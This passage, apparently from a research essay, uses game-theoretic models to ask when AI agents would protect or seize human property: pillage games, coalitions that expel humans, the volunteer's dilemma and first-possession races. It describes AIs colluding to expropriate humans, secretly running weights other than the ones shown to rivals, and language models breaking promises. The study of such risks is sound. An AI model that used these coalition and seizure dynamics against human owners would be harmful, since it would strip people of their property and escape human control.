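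Researchers have studied a simplified version of mind inspection in which the players are programs that read each other's code. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), language models wrote programs that analysed and adapted to an opponent's code. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues examine how such programs play the prisoner's dilemma in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026). A program called CliqueBot cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. Two CliqueBots therefore cooperate, and neither side can gain by submitting different code, because the other side's program would detect the change and betray it. Without inspection, the two sides would betray each other.

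A second program, DupocBot, cooperates only if it can prove, within a set proof length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. If the length limit is large enough, two DupocBots can both find such a proof and will cooperate, even though each one's decision depends on the other's.

CliqueBot follows an extreme version of the AI-only rule, cooperating only with copies of itself. DupocBot cooperates with any program it can prove will cooperate, however that program is written, but a human brain isn't a program that another agent can read. The threat of retaliation also deters both programs from defecting, whereas humans who can't defend their property can't retaliate.

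In experiments by Duclaux and colleagues, programs that could see more of one another sustained more cooperation. But the researchers also proved that if both players can change what their programs do without changing what the other sees, only the outcomes possible without inspection remain stable. An AI could make such a change by letting rivals examine its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and then secretly running a different set. Assadi adds that neural networks are opaque even to themselves and more like brains than like formally verifiable software. He thinks sharing weights might help but would not remove every barrier.

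The makers of a jointly built enforcer, which Assadi calls a treaty bot, would also have to inspect it, because one party could hide a back door that a less capable party might not notice. If the agents instead merged into a single successor, they would no longer have to trust one another afterwards. But they would first have to agree on how much weight to give each agent's goals, so private information could still prevent the merger. Assadi told AXRP that he saw no obvious use for merging and thought it would be more useful to simulate a prospective business partner in a thousand situations to see whether the partner would commit fraud. If all the leading agents did merge, they would become a dominant agent, and the protection that depends on rivalry would disappear even though none of them had pulled ahead of the others.

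Agents could use better inspection to confirm either that their rivals would defend every existing title or that they would rob humans but never an AI. In the earlier example with ten agents, each would gain 1 from a seizure, and a 2 per cent risk of losing its own property was enough to deter it. If inspection reduced that risk to almost nothing, selfish agents would choose the seizure. Reliable inspection is therefore likely to make human owners less safe, unless enough agents already want to protect them.

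### Does law depend on sympathy?

Human law protects many people who couldn't protect themselves. It might do the same among AI agents if it depends on features that any group of agents would share, rather than on human sympathy or conformity.

Some of these features don't depend on kindness. In a large group where nobody can overpower all the rest, anyone who wants to rob a minority has to win over most of the people who would otherwise punish the robbery. Everyone they approach risks punishment for joining, and perhaps for failing to report the plot. A bigger plot is more likely to succeed but harder to keep secret. People may also refuse to join because they fear the precedent.

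Criminals, hated minorities and foreigners in wartime receive little sympathy, so their treatment under the law helps show how much sympathy adds to legal protection. Majorities have often taken their property, by force or under a legal pretext. Yet in most cases these groups have probably fared better than they would have with no law at all. This is only a rough impression of history, but it suggests that law without sympathy offers some protection, with many exceptions. People who lack empathy also mostly obey the law, but they live among people who have empathy, so their behaviour doesn't show what a whole society of people without empathy would do.

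Conformity could help or harm human owners. Agents that copied one another would be slow to abandon existing law, but once enough of them had done so, the rest would follow quickly.

A clear distinction between AIs and humans would weaken even the protection that doesn't depend on sympathy. If every agent expected the others to side with AIs, an agent that wanted to rob humans wouldn't have to recruit accomplices in secret and risk being reported.

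### What would sharpen or blur the line

A rule protecting only AIs' property would be most stable if AIs and humans had separate laws, courts or territory from the start. This is a problem for Goldstein's suggestion to give AIs physical territory so that both sides have similar things to lose and can agree on limits to war. Territory might make a war less destructive, but it would also create a border beyond which the agents could stop respecting property rights. The rule would also be more stable if the AIs were similar enough to expect the same behaviour from one another and could easily verify that behaviour.

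Assadi thinks expropriation is most likely when a powerful and sharply separate society of AIs suddenly encounters human society. His closest historical parallel is Tasmania, where Europeans in the nineteenth century met people with far simpler technology, no shared legal system and no authorities to negotiate with. The Europeans killed many of them and sent the survivors to a penal colony. If various AIs instead develop gradually inside organisations that also include humans, Assadi expects them to behave more like Amazon and the ice cream seller.

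Owning companies jointly with humans wouldn't automatically give AIs a reason to defend human shareholders. If a human and an AI each owned half of a company, cancelling the human's shares would leave the AI with all of it. Joint ownership offers more protection when it is hard to tell whose property is whose. For example, an AI might manage a trust that holds a human's savings, and the trust might own part of a fund that has lent money to another AI's factory. To enforce a rule that protected only AI property, the agents would have to trace who ultimately benefited from every asset, including those of AI owners.

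Uploads such as Hanson's ems would also make it harder to separate humans from AIs. If the agents counted uploads as AIs, some humans could keep their property by uploading themselves. If they counted uploads as humans, they would also have to classify an AI trained to imitate a particular person, or a mind that was part upload and part AI. Each decision would give some agents near the boundary a reason to fear the rule.

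Wide gaps in strength between AIs could have a similar effect. Suppose the ten agents in the earlier example see a 5 per cent chance that an AI-only rule will later narrow to exclude some AIs. A strong agent with a one-in-ten chance of exclusion if that happens faces a total risk of 0.5 per cent. This is below its break-even point of 1 per cent, so it supports the seizure. A weak agent with an even chance of exclusion faces a total risk of 2.5 per cent and opposes it. Human owners would then have allies among the weaker AIs, provided those AIs were strong enough to affect the outcome.

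Human property could become easier to separate from AI property over time, even in a society where the two began thoroughly mixed. If the human share of wealth fell from a tenth to a thousandth, the agents would have far fewer assets to trace and would disturb far fewer AI owners in the search.

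## When does a balance of power protect a weak owner?

A weak owner can be safe among strong rivals if one of them would be worse off letting another rob the owner, or wants the owner as an ally. AI agents could then protect human property without caring about humans or fearing that a seizure would set a precedent. Economists and political scientists have modelled this in worlds without courts or police, where strong groups can take from weak ones. The models differ on which weak owners survive, but in all of them an owner needs some power of its own.

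### Pillage games

*Pillage and property* (Jordan, 2006) introduced pillage games as a model of anarchy. The players own a fixed amount of wealth between them, and any group can take from a less powerful group with certainty. The cost of seizure, c, is zero, so only opposing power can prevent a seizure.

In Jordan's leading example, a group's power is its members' total wealth. A seizure succeeds if the players who gain from it start out with more wealth than the players who lose. Players who neither gain nor lose stay out.

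Suppose A owns half of all wealth, and B and C own a quarter each. A can take B's quarter if C stands by. But A would then own three quarters and could take C's property too. If C expects this, it will side with B. Together they own as much as A, and A needs more wealth than its opponents to win, so B and C keep their property.

A could instead ask B to help it rob C. If A kept any of the loot, it would own more than half of everything and could rob B next, so B would refuse. If B kept all the loot, A would gain nothing by helping, and B can't beat C alone because B and C are equally rich.

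Jordan describes such balances with the stable set, an older idea from game theory. A set of possible divisions of the wealth is stable if it meets two conditions. No group has both the power and the motive to move from one division in the set to another. From every division outside the set, some group has both the power and the motive to move to one inside it. *Spatial Pillage Game* (Jung, 2008) restates Jordan's result for the game where wealth is power. That game has only one stable set, which contains every division in which each player owns either nothing or a share from the series 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on.

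Without foresight, very few of these divisions would last. Jung shows that the only divisions nobody can upset in a single move are those where one player owns everything or two players own half each. The division 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 lasts only because C thinks about what A would do after robbing B. Jordan proved that a stable set consists of the divisions that farsighted players would leave alone if they shared consistent expectations about what follows each seizure. Theorists still disagree about how to define foresight, and *Rational expectations and farsighted stability* applies two newer definitions to pillage games.

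Foresight protects an owner much less if that owner is poorer than everyone else. Suppose two AI agents own 50 and 48 per cent of all wealth and the human side owns 2 per cent. The AI with 48 per cent can take the human share. Each AI then owns half, and neither can rob the other. The richer AI loses nothing if this happens, so it has no reason to prevent it.

The human side owns nothing in any stable division if it is a single player and poorer than every AI. In a stable division, at least two players must have the smallest nonzero holding. If that holding is 1/64, for example, every larger holding is an even number of 64ths. The total is also an even number of 64ths, so the number of players with exactly 1/64 must be even. If the human side owned anything, its holding would be the smallest, and no AI would have the same amount.

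Humans could keep some property if they counted as two equally rich players. For example, if three AIs owned 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 of all property, two humans could own 1/16 each. The AI with 1/8 could rob either human alone but not both together, and each human would defend the other for fear of being robbed next. This safety is fragile, because a year of unequal growth would upset these exact ratios.

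### Strength that doesn't come from wealth

People who live on dividends may own a lot and still be unable to fight. *Asymmetric majority pillage games* (Kerber, Rowat and Yoshihara, 2023) comes closer to this case by defining each player's power as its wealth plus a fixed strength. Suppose total wealth is 1, two AIs have fixed strengths of 0.8 and 0.6, and the human side has none. Even if the human side owned everything, its power would be 1, and the AIs could take it all with their combined power of 1.4.

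A theorem by Kerber and colleagues implies that only three divisions are then beyond challenge: one AI owns everything, the other AI owns everything, or the stronger AI owns 0.4 and the weaker one 0.6, which gives each AI a total power of 1.2. The human side owns nothing in any of them.

The model's assumptions still favor humans, because in pillage games anyone who becomes richer also becomes more powerful. That may be true of an owner who can spend the money on guards, but it isn't true of a shareholder whose claim depends on a register kept by someone else.

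Fixed strength can also help a poor player. In another version, each member adds more power to a group than all the wealth in the world would, so the larger group always wins and wealth only breaks ties. Rowat and Kerber (2014), in *Sufficient conditions for unique stable sets in three agent pillage games*, note that with three players the stable set then has three divisions, each giving two players half the wealth each and the third nothing. A human side that counted as a full member would get half in two of the three divisions, however poor it was at the start. But the model doesn't determine which pair will form.

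Expectations can affect how much a weak agent owns even when everyone's strength is known. *Pillage games with multiple stable sets* (MacKenzie, Kerber and Rowat, 2015) describes a game with one powerful agent and three weak ones. At almost every division of wealth, the powerful agent can rob all the others. At four exceptional divisions, the weak agents together are just strong enough to resist it. The game has two stable sets. With one choice of numbers, a particular weak agent owns either 10 per cent of the wealth or nothing in one set, and either 45 per cent or nothing in the other. The difference comes only from which divisions the agents expect to last. MacKenzie and colleagues designed the game to disprove a conjecture, so it is little evidence of how common such cases are, but it shows that focal points can matter even where power decides everything.

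Distance seems to offer only temporary protection. In Jung's version of the game, players live in different regions and can combine their power only if they meet in the same region. Suppose one player owns 60 per cent and two others own 20 per cent each in separate regions. This division can be part of a stable set because the rich player can't rob both at once, but Jung considers it implausible, since the rich player could rob them in turn. Once players can foresee this, the lasting divisions of wealth are the same as without distance.

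### Coalitions that can survive their own success

In pillage games, the loot makes the winners stronger. In *Coalition Formation in Non-democracies*, Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2008) instead give each player a fixed amount of power that does not depend on wealth. They study countries where no institution can enforce political promises, so allies who defeat a rival may turn on one another afterwards.

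A coalition can expel everyone else if it has more than half of the group's total power. Expelled players get nothing and can't return. In the simplest version, the survivors divide all resources in proportion to their power.

A coalition is self-enforcing if any subgroup strong enough to expel the rest would then be vulnerable to a split itself. A single player is always self-enforcing. Two players of unequal power never are, because the stronger would expel the weaker. Three players of unequal power can be, if none of them is stronger than the other two combined. Any two could expel the third, but the weaker of the two refuses because the stronger would then expel it.

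*Coalition Formation in Non-democracies* gives an example with four players whose powers are 3, 4, 5 and 10. The strongest player needs allies, but the others refuse to join it because it is stronger than any two of them combined and would later expel its allies. Instead, the three weaker players, whose combined power is 12, expel the strongest and leave it with nothing. None of the three can then overpower the other two.

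If several self-enforcing coalitions could win, the one with the least total power takes over. Each of its members gets a larger share than it would in a stronger coalition, and together they have enough power to impose that outcome. If no smaller coalition qualifies, the whole group stays together.

### Two AIs, three AIs and a human side

Suppose two AIs have powers of 20 and 19, and the humans act as one player with a power of 2. The total is 41, so a coalition needs more than 20.5 to win, and the stronger AI can't win alone. It would like the weaker AI's help to expel the humans, but the weaker AI refuses because it would then face the stronger AI alone, 19 against 20, and lose. The humans won't help either AI expel the other, because the remaining AI would then expel them, so all three players stay.

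If the human side has a power of only 0.5, the total is 39.5 and the stronger AI's 20 is more than half, so it expels both the weaker AI and the humans. The human side needs a power of at least 1 to prevent this, because the two AIs' powers differ by 1. If the AIs' powers were 20 and 19.8, a human side with a power of 0.5 would be strong enough.

If there is a third AI with a power of 18 and the human side has 2, the total is 59 and a coalition needs more than 29.5 to win. No two AIs can trust each other, so a winning coalition needs a third member. All three AIs could unite, with a combined power of 57. The two weaker AIs and the humans also have a majority, with a combined power of 39, and no member can overpower the other two. This is the weakest self-enforcing coalition that can win, so it takes over and expels the strongest AI. The AI with a power of 19 gets nearly half of all resources,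 compared with a third if the three AIs had united.

If the humans have a power of 0.5, this coalition doesn't form. The AI with a power of 19 would be stronger than the humans and the AI with a power of 18 combined, so the weaker AI would expect to be expelled and doesn't join. The three AIs unite instead and leave the humans out.

The humans may survive but still lose property. If the three members have powers of 20, 19 and 2, with the humans holding 2, the humans get 2/41 of all resources, or just under 5 per cent. They would lose most of their property if they had owned 30 per cent of all resources, but gain if they had owned 1 per cent. The other members need the humans' power but have no reason to respect their property titles.

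### Why human safety depends on distrust between AIs

In these examples, the human side survives because the AIs can't rely on each other. Suppose the stronger AI has a power of 20, the weaker AI 19 and the humans 2. Both AIs would do better if the stronger one could credibly promise not to attack the weaker. They could then expel the humans, which would raise the stronger AI's share from 48.8 to 51.3 per cent and the weaker one's from 46.3 to 48.7 per cent. If AIs could make such promises credible by inspecting each other's code, they would no longer need a weak third party to deter attacks on each other.

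Strong defences would have a similar effect. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin also allow for rules under which a coalition needs more than a simple majority of power to win. If it needs 60 per cent, the weaker AI no longer has to fear the stronger one, which has only 51 per cent of their combined power. Together the two AIs have 95 per cent of all power, so they can safely expel the humans. Weapons and computer systems that favour the defender might therefore make AIs safer from one another and leave humans more exposed.

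The AIs could also make themselves equally powerful if they could transfer power, for instance by handing over robots or computers. If the stronger AI gave the weaker one 0.5, each would have 19.5 and neither could expel the other. They could then expel the humans and each take half of everything, which is more than either had before.

Transfers could also bring humans into a winning coalition. In the example with three AIs and a human side of 0.5, the AI with a power of 19 could give the humans 0.6. The powers would then be 20, 18.4, 18 and 1.1, and the two weaker AIs and the humans would form a self-enforcing majority. The AI that made the transfer would get 49 per cent of all resources instead of 33 per cent.

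The same two AIs could get 50 per cent each by making their powers exactly equal and leaving humans out. But if one of them later became even slightly stronger, it could expel the other. A human ally would give them some room for error.

Companies sometimes strengthen a weaker ally. MacKenzie and colleagues mention that Google sold patents to HTC, which made phones that ran Google's Android software, and that HTC brought its own patent case against Apple days later. HTC was useful to Google as a phone maker as well as an ally. If people supply no useful labour, their support alone would have to make them worth strengthening.

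### States that no winning coalition needs

Political scientists have asked when a balance of power protects a weak country. *The Balance of Power* (1989), by Niou, Ordeshook and Rose, models countries that each control a share of a fixed total of resources. A coalition wins if it controls more than half. A country is essential if at least one winning coalition would lose its majority without it. In this model, essential countries survive, and other countries absorb the inessential ones.

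An essential player may still have to give up some of its resources to survive. Suppose two AIs hold 20 and 19 units of resources and humans hold 2. Any two of the three have a majority together, so all three are essential. The AIs might threaten to divide the humans' share so that each AI ends up with 20.5. The humans can respond by giving 0.5 to the stronger AI and keeping 1.5. The stronger AI then has exactly half of the total, as much as it would have had after the attack, and the weaker AI can't win without its help.

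In Jordan's game, the weaker AI could take the remaining 1.5 by itself if the other AI stood by, because it would only have to be stronger than its victims. In the model of Niou, Ordeshook and Rose, the weaker AI would need a majority of all resources, so the other AI's resources protect the victims even if that AI stays neutral. Human owners would be safer if an attacker had to be strong enough to face everyone else at once.

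The number of AIs also affects whether anyone needs the humans. The table applies the rules of the two models to AIs with powers of 20, 19, 18 and so on.

| Powers of the AIs | Human power | Who rules under Acemoglu and colleagues' model | Human side under Niou and colleagues' model |
|---|---:|---|---|
| 20, 19 | 2 | Both AIs and the humans | Essential |
| 20, 19 | 0.5 | The AI with 20 | Inessential |
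| 20, 19, 18 | 2 | The AIs with 19 and 18, and the humans | Inessential |
| 20, 19, 18 | 0.5 | All three AIs | Inessential |
| 20, 19, 18, 17 | 2 | The AIs with 19 and 18, and the humans | Essential |
| 20, 19, 18, 17 | 0.5 | The AIs with 19, 18 and 17 | Essential |
| 20, 19, 18, 17, 16 | 2 | The AIs with 18, 17 and 16 | Inessential |
| 20, 19, 18, 17, 16 | 0.5 | The AIs with 18, 17 and 16 | Inessential |

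The two models give different results for three AIs and a human side of 2. Under Niou, Ordeshook and Rose's rule, the humans are inessential because any two of the AIs have a majority without them. In Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin's model, the humans are safe because two AIs would not trust each other without a third member.

The two models also give different answers when there are four AIs and the human side has a power of 0.5. The AIs can split into two camps with a power of 37 each, and even a tiny human side can then tip the balance. But three of the AIs can also form a self-enforcing coalition and ignore the humans. Which model is the better guide depends mainly on whether allies would turn on one another after winning.

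In both models, adding another AI does not always make humans safer. In Niou, Ordeshook and Rose's model, a weak human side matters when the AIs can split into two almost equal camps, which is easier with an even number of similar AIs. In the other model, a human side of 2 survives with two, three or four AIs but not with five, because three of the five AIs then have a majority without the humans, and two AIs plus the humans do not.

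### Wealth, coercive power and usefulness as an ally

In Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin's model, the balance of power would not protect humans who had no coercive power, however much they owned. They couldn't turn a losing coalition into a winning one, so no AI would need them as partners. Even poor humans could survive if they controlled something that affected which coalition won.

The examples probably overstate the human side's power by setting it at a tenth of a leading AI's. They also assume that all humans act together. If humans split evenly between two coalitions, each half might be too weak to affect the outcome.

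The ability to cause damage isn't always useful to an ally. Insurgents can inflict losses on anyone who seizes their property, but an AI that needs help against a rival may get little help from people who can only sabotage what is near them. Humans who could cut off the rival's electricity would be more useful allies.

AIs would also have to be willing to accept human allies. If three AIs with strengths of 20, 19 and 18 all expected one another to side with AIs against humans, each would look only for AI partners. A human side with a strength of 2 would then make no difference, and the three AIs would unite as they do when the human side is too weak.

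### If seizure is costly, power is uncertain or wealth can grow

All three models leave out the resources an AI would spend directly on seizing property. If seizure used up resources, some of the small holdings that are exposed in the models could be safe, although an AI would still have to decide whether to spend those resources or wait for another AI to do so.

The models also assume that everyone knows how powerful everyone else is. Rowat and Kerber think costless seizure makes most sense when this is true, because the weaker side can see that it would lose and gives in without a fight. They give the example of merchant ships that surrender to pirates. If the AIs couldn't measure human power, humans with a power of 0.5 might survive by appearing to have a power of 2. But the AIs might also attack humans with a power of 2 because they mistook it for 0.5, and the fight could destroy human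 property even if the attack failed.

None of the models includes production. Total wealth stays the same after a seizure, so the economic damage that Assadi expects from insecure property can't deter anyone in them.

Growth could also destroy a balance that protects humans. Suppose the two AIs start with powers of 20 and 19 and grow by 30 per cent a year, while human power starts at 2 and grows by 3 per cent a year. The gap between the AIs starts at 1 and exceeds human power after about three years. The stronger AI could then expel both the weaker AI and the humans. The weaker AI would therefore have a reason to help the humans become more powerful before then, if it could do so without becoming much weaker itself.

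## Would AI agents leave the cost of seizure to one another?

If AI agents would all share the seized property, each would do better if another agent took on the burden of seizing it. Human owners could then stay safe because no agent wanted to take on that burden, even if every agent wanted the seizure to happen. This could hold back even agents that didn't fear setting a precedent and had no use for human allies.

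### Why large groups leave things undone

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that people often fail to act on an interest they share. Anyone who will enjoy a benefit whether or not they helped provide it is tempted to free-ride, and Olson thought this problem gets worse as the group gets larger. In *Let Me, or Let George?* (2017), Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo give the example of drivers who pass debris on a busy road. One phone call would help them all, but each driver may expect another to make it.

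*Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985), by the sociologist Andreas Diekmann, models this problem as a simple game. Everyone benefits if at least one player acts, but whoever acts bears a loss. In the case of seizure, each of N agents gains b if any agent seizes the human holdings, and an agent that acts also loses c, which is less than b. If nobody acts, nobody gains anything.

An agent that acts is sure of b − c. If each of the others acts with probability p, an agent that waits gets b unless all N − 1 of them also wait, so it expects b × [1 − (1 − p)^(N−1)]. When all the agents behave alike, they can be content to leave the choice to chance only if acting and waiting pay equally well. This requires

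c = b × (1 − p)^(N−1).

Each agent therefore acts with probability 1 − (c/b)^(1/(N−1)), and the chance that nobody acts is (c/b)^(N/(N−1)).

Suppose the human holdings are worth 100 (V), seizing them costs 20 (c), and all the agents share the loot equally, so each gets 100 divided by the number of agents (b).

| Number of agents | Share for each (b) | Chance that each acts | Chance that nobody acts |
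|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 100 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 50 | 60% | 16% |
| 3 | 33.3 | 23% | 46% |
| 4 | 25 | 7% | 74% |
| 5 or more | 20 or less | 0% | 100% |

With five agents, each agent's share is worth only as much as the seizure costs, so none gains by acting. Human owners would be completely safe, even though the agents together would gain 80 by robbing them.

Most of the protection that free-riding gives humans comes from the agents having to divide what they seize, which shrinks each agent's share as their number grows. If each agent gained the full 100 however many others there were, the chance that nobody acts would be 4 per cent with two agents and 12 per cent with four, and it would never exceed 20 per cent. Agents might all gain in full if, for example, they wanted to end a human veto over new power stations.

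### Taking turns and waiting

The formulas assume that all the agents behave alike. But one agent could always act while the others always wait, and none would gain by changing its behaviour alone. With two agents, the one that acts would net 30 and the other would get 50. If up to four agents can agree on which of them acts, the humans are certain to lose their property.

Each agent would rather wait for another to act, so talking may not settle which of them does. Diekmann thought that the volunteer's dilemma had a clear rational solution only if the players could communicate freely, but they would also have to believe one another. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), nine language models played the game in groups of three to ten. On average, they broke their public promises between 35 and 41 per cent of the time, with no clear trend as the groups grew.

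Agents that deal with one another repeatedly could take turns bearing the cost of seizure. *The infinitely repeated volunteer's dilemma* reports an experiment in which pairs of people mostly took turns when acting cost them both the same. When the costs differed, the person with the lower cost was more likely to act. AI agents could seize human land one region at a time, with a different agent bearing the cost each time.

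The agents' inability to coordinate may only delay a seizure. Suppose two agents can act in any year, and each values a gain next year at 90 per cent of the same gain now. If they behave alike, each has a 13 per cent chance of acting each year, and the humans have a 6 per cent chance of keeping their property for ten years. With four agents, the humans have an even chance of keeping it for about 21 years. With five or more, the humans could keep it indefinitely, but only while V stays below c times the number of agents.

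### When the taker keeps everything

Free-riding protects humans only if an agent that stays out still gets a share of what is seized. If one agent can keep all 100, it nets 80 by acting and gets nothing by waiting for another agent to act. This is true however many rivals it has, and the agents may race to be first.

Whether the gain from a seizure is shared depends partly on the kind of property. If AI agents cancelled the human shares in a company, every remaining shareholder would own more of it, including those that had not helped. If they cancelled government bonds, all taxpayers would benefit. But a single agent could take a field or a bank balance and keep it for itself. Free-riding may therefore protect human shareholders better than human landowners.

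An agent doesn't have to keep everything for this protection to fail. Suppose ten agents let whoever seizes the holdings keep 15 of the 100, and all ten share the remaining 85 equally. The taker gets 23.5 and pays 20, so it would act if it expected nobody else to. But it would rather let another agent act and collect 8.5 at no cost. If the taker's bonus rises to 20, it covers the whole cost, and waiting no longer has an advantage. The taker can also keep the loot while others bear the cost. Settlers who wanted land, for instance, often left the fighting to an army.

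### Agents that split the cost

Agents that acted together might be able to split the cost. Weesie and Franzen (1998), in *Cost Sharing in a Volunteer's Dilemma*, analysed a version where everyone who acts pays an equal part of c, which makes each player more likely to act. In the example with V at 100 and c at 20, cost sharing lowers the chance that nobody acts from 16 to 6 per cent with two agents and from 74 to 57 per cent with four. With five or more, the chance is still 100 per cent, because an agent acting alone would pay the full 20 for a share worth 20 or less.

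A binding contract would remove this obstacle. Ten agents could each agree to pay 2 towards the seizure and receive 10, for a net gain of 8. An agent that refused to sign could still collect its 10 without paying, so the contract would have to take effect only if all ten signed. Any agent that refused would then get nothing. A hundred agents could each pay 0.2 and receive 1 under the same terms. Salib and Goldstein hope that the ability to make enforceable contracts will keep the peace between humans and AIs, but it could also help AIs share the cost of seizing human property.

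Agents that trust one another could manage without a formal contract. *On the repeated volunteer's dilemma with equal cost sharing* (2026) proves that sufficiently patient players can sustain any efficient arrangement by threatening to stop cooperating permanently if anyone fails to act when expected. The agents could also form blocs. Konrad's *Multiple teams and the volunteer's dilemma* (2025) finds that if teams can coordinate internally at no cost, the players' total payoff depends only on the number of teams. Ten agents in two equal blocs would therefore behave much like two agents. Each bloc would expect 50 from the seizure, and the chance that neither acted would be 16 per cent rather than 100.

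Joining forces may also lower the total cost of seizure. *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (2025) gives the example of navies fighting pirates, where each country can patrol only the waters nearest its own coast. In this model, each extra participant greatly reduces the cost to the others, and if initial costs are low enough, larger groups are more likely to act. But each player's benefit stays the same as the group grows, so the result doesn't directly apply to seized property, which the agents would have to divide.

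### One large agent, or a cheaper seizure

The number of agents also matters less when they are unequal. Suppose one agent would receive 30 of the 100 and nine others would split the remaining 70. The large agent would net 10 even if it paid the whole cost of 20, so it acts and the others free-ride. None of the others could profit by acting alone. Olson called a group with such a member "privileged". Even a thousand agents would give humans no protection if one of them could expect more than 20 from the seizure.

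Better technology could make seizure profitable even for equal agents. With ten agents and V at 100, each share is worth 10, so nobody acts while c is 20. If c falls to 5, the chance that nobody acts is 46 per cent, and if it falls to 2, the chance is 17 per cent. A rise in the value of human land would have the same effect. No agent has a reason to act alone if N is at least V divided by c. With the earlier figures of 243 for V and 10 for c, this would take 25 agents.

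Some agents may also have a much lower cost of seizure than others. Battaglini and Palfrey (2024), in *Welfare in the volunteer's dilemma*, show that when players have different costs, each player's expected payoff rises as the group grows, towards what the player with the lowest possible cost would get on its own. The free-rider problem eventually disappears because the group is almost certain to include a player with a very low cost. If agents shared the loot, each agent's gain would shrink as the group grew, but one with a new way to break into property registers might still profit from a small share.

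### What happens when people play the game

Experiments support only half of Diekmann's prediction about group size. Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, tested people in groups of 2, 3, 6, 9 and 12 over 20 rounds. Each player received 1 if anyone volunteered and 0.2 if nobody did, and volunteering cost 0.2, so each player gained four times that cost from having a volunteer. People volunteered less often in larger groups, as Diekmann's formula predicts. But larger groups were also less likely to end up with no volunteer, which is the opposite of what the formula predicts.

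The table compares the formula with volunteering rates from *Application: Quantal Response Equilibrium and the Volunteer's Dilemma*. The rates are estimates fitted to the data, not raw counts, and the last column assumes that people decide independently.

| Group size | Each volunteers: formula | Each volunteers: fitted | Nobody volunteers: formula | Nobody volunteers: fitted |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
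| 2 | 75% | 67% | 6% | 11% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% | 13% | 13% |
| 6 | 24% | 31% | 19% | 11% |
| 9 | 16% | 24% | 21% | 9% |
| 12 | 12% | 20% | 22% | 7% |

Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, explain the difference by allowing for noise in people's choices, which comes from mistakes or from motives that the model leaves out. People make a mistake less often when they would lose more by it. With the noise estimated from this experiment, the chance that a person volunteers never falls below about 10 per cent, so in a large enough group somebody will almost certainly act.

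Kopányi-Peuker (2018), in *Yes, I'll do it*, found the same pattern in much larger groups. The 648 participants each decided once whether to volunteer, in a group of 3, 15, 39 or about 100. Everyone in a group received 10 euros if anyone volunteered, and volunteering cost either 5 or 8 euros. Only 67 per cent of the groups of three had a volunteer when the cost was 5 euros, and 41 per cent when it was 8, but every larger group had at least one. Diekmann's formula gives a group of 15 a 79 per cent chance of having no volunteer at 8 euros. The evidence for the largest sizes is limited, because there was only one group of 39 and one of about 100 at each cost. In the groups of about 100, roughly a fifth of the people volunteered, although one volunteer would have been enough.

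These experiments differ from the case that protects humans best. Each person's benefit stayed the same as the group grew, whereas AI agents sharing loot would each get less. People may also volunteer partly because it helps others. Bergstrom and colleagues let people give up 1 or 4 dollars to help a group member who had missed out on a 10-dollar bonus, and estimated that 15 to 36 per cent would rather do it themselves than leave it to someone else. The share was highest when helping cost 1 dollar and the experimenters named the donors. AI agents might not share this preference when the task is robbing humans, even if the other agents would benefit.

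AI agents might not follow Diekmann's formula either. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) points out that when copies of one language model play together, an agent that follows a fixed rule can appear to respond to the stakes. If AI agents had a fixed habit of leaving human property alone, they might keep to it even after seizure became profitable. If a few had a habit of taking risks, they might act when a careful agent would wait.

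### Who would pay to punish a thief?

Free-riding also weakens the defence of human property. Punishing a thief takes effort, and every agent that fears the theft will set a precedent benefits from the punishment, whether or not it helped. Weesie and Franzen describe the same problem among restaurant customers who dislike a smoker but leave somebody else to complain.

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that ten AI agents hold 99 each and humans hold 10. One agent takes the 10 at no cost and keeps all of it. If the seizure creates a 2 per cent risk that each of the other nine will lose everything, each expects to lose about 2. Together they would gain by paying 5 to punish the thief and remove the risk, but none would pay 5 alone to save about 2.

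If punishing the thief cost only 1, a single agent could profit by doing it, but each would still prefer that another agent did. Diekmann's formula then gives a 46 per cent chance that nobody acts. The thief would have a 54 per cent chance of being punished, so the penalty would have to exceed about 18.5 to outweigh the gain of 10.

With a hundred agents holding 9.9 each, the thief would still gain 10, but each of the others would expect to lose only 0.2, so none would pay even 1 to punish the thief. More agents can therefore make human property safer when they would have to share what they seize, and less safe when one of them can keep it.

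The agents could give a thief's property to whoever punished the thief. The punisher would then receive a gain that the others didn't share, but agents would also have a reason to accuse innocent owners. The agents could instead pay for a common police force, but a force strong enough to overpower any group of them would be a dominant agent.

An agent with large holdings might pay for the defence without any reward. If one agent held 495 and faced the same 2 per cent risk, it would expect to lose 9.9, so it would gain by paying 5 to punish the thief.

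## When would AI agents race to take what is unguarded?

If an agent can keep everything it takes and expects a rival to seize unguarded property soon, it has a reason to seize that property first. Human owners could then lose their property years before a lone agent would have taken it.

### Why rivals move too early

Under the rule economists call "first possession", an unowned thing belongs to whoever gets to it first. Yoram Barzel showed in a 1968 paper on the timing of inventions that this rule can make people act too early. Haddock's *First Possession Versus Optimal Timing* applies Barzel's model to farmland. A farmer in the East earns 200 a year. A vacant plot in the West would also earn 200 in some future break-even year, with 10 more in each later year and 10 less in each earlier one. Before the break-even year, a farmer would earn more by staying in the East. But since the first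 arrival gets to keep the plot, one farmer would move a year early and give up 10 to secure the higher income later. Another would move two years early to beat the first. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, somebody moves ten years early, when the losses up to the break-even year exactly cancel all the later gains.

Falling costs can have the same effect on a seizure. Suppose human holdings are worth 100 and seizing them would cost 200 today, but that cost halves every year and the interest rate is 5 per cent.

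| Year | Cost of seizure | Net gain in that year | Net gain valued today |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 200 | −100 | −100 |
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 50 | 50 | 45 |
| 3 | 25 | 75 | 65 |
| 4 | 12.5 | 87.5 | 72 |
| 5 | 6.3 | 93.8 | 73 |
| 6 | 3.1 | 96.9 | 72 |

A lone agent does best to wait about 4.9 years. By then the cost of seizing the holdings is below 7, and waiting longer would save less than the agent would lose by getting them later. But if a second agent wants the same holdings, it can act slightly before 4.9 years and take everything. The first agent would then plan to act earlier still, and so on until year 1, when the cost equals the value of the holdings and neither agent profits. The owners therefore lose their property almost four years earlier than they would to a lone agent.

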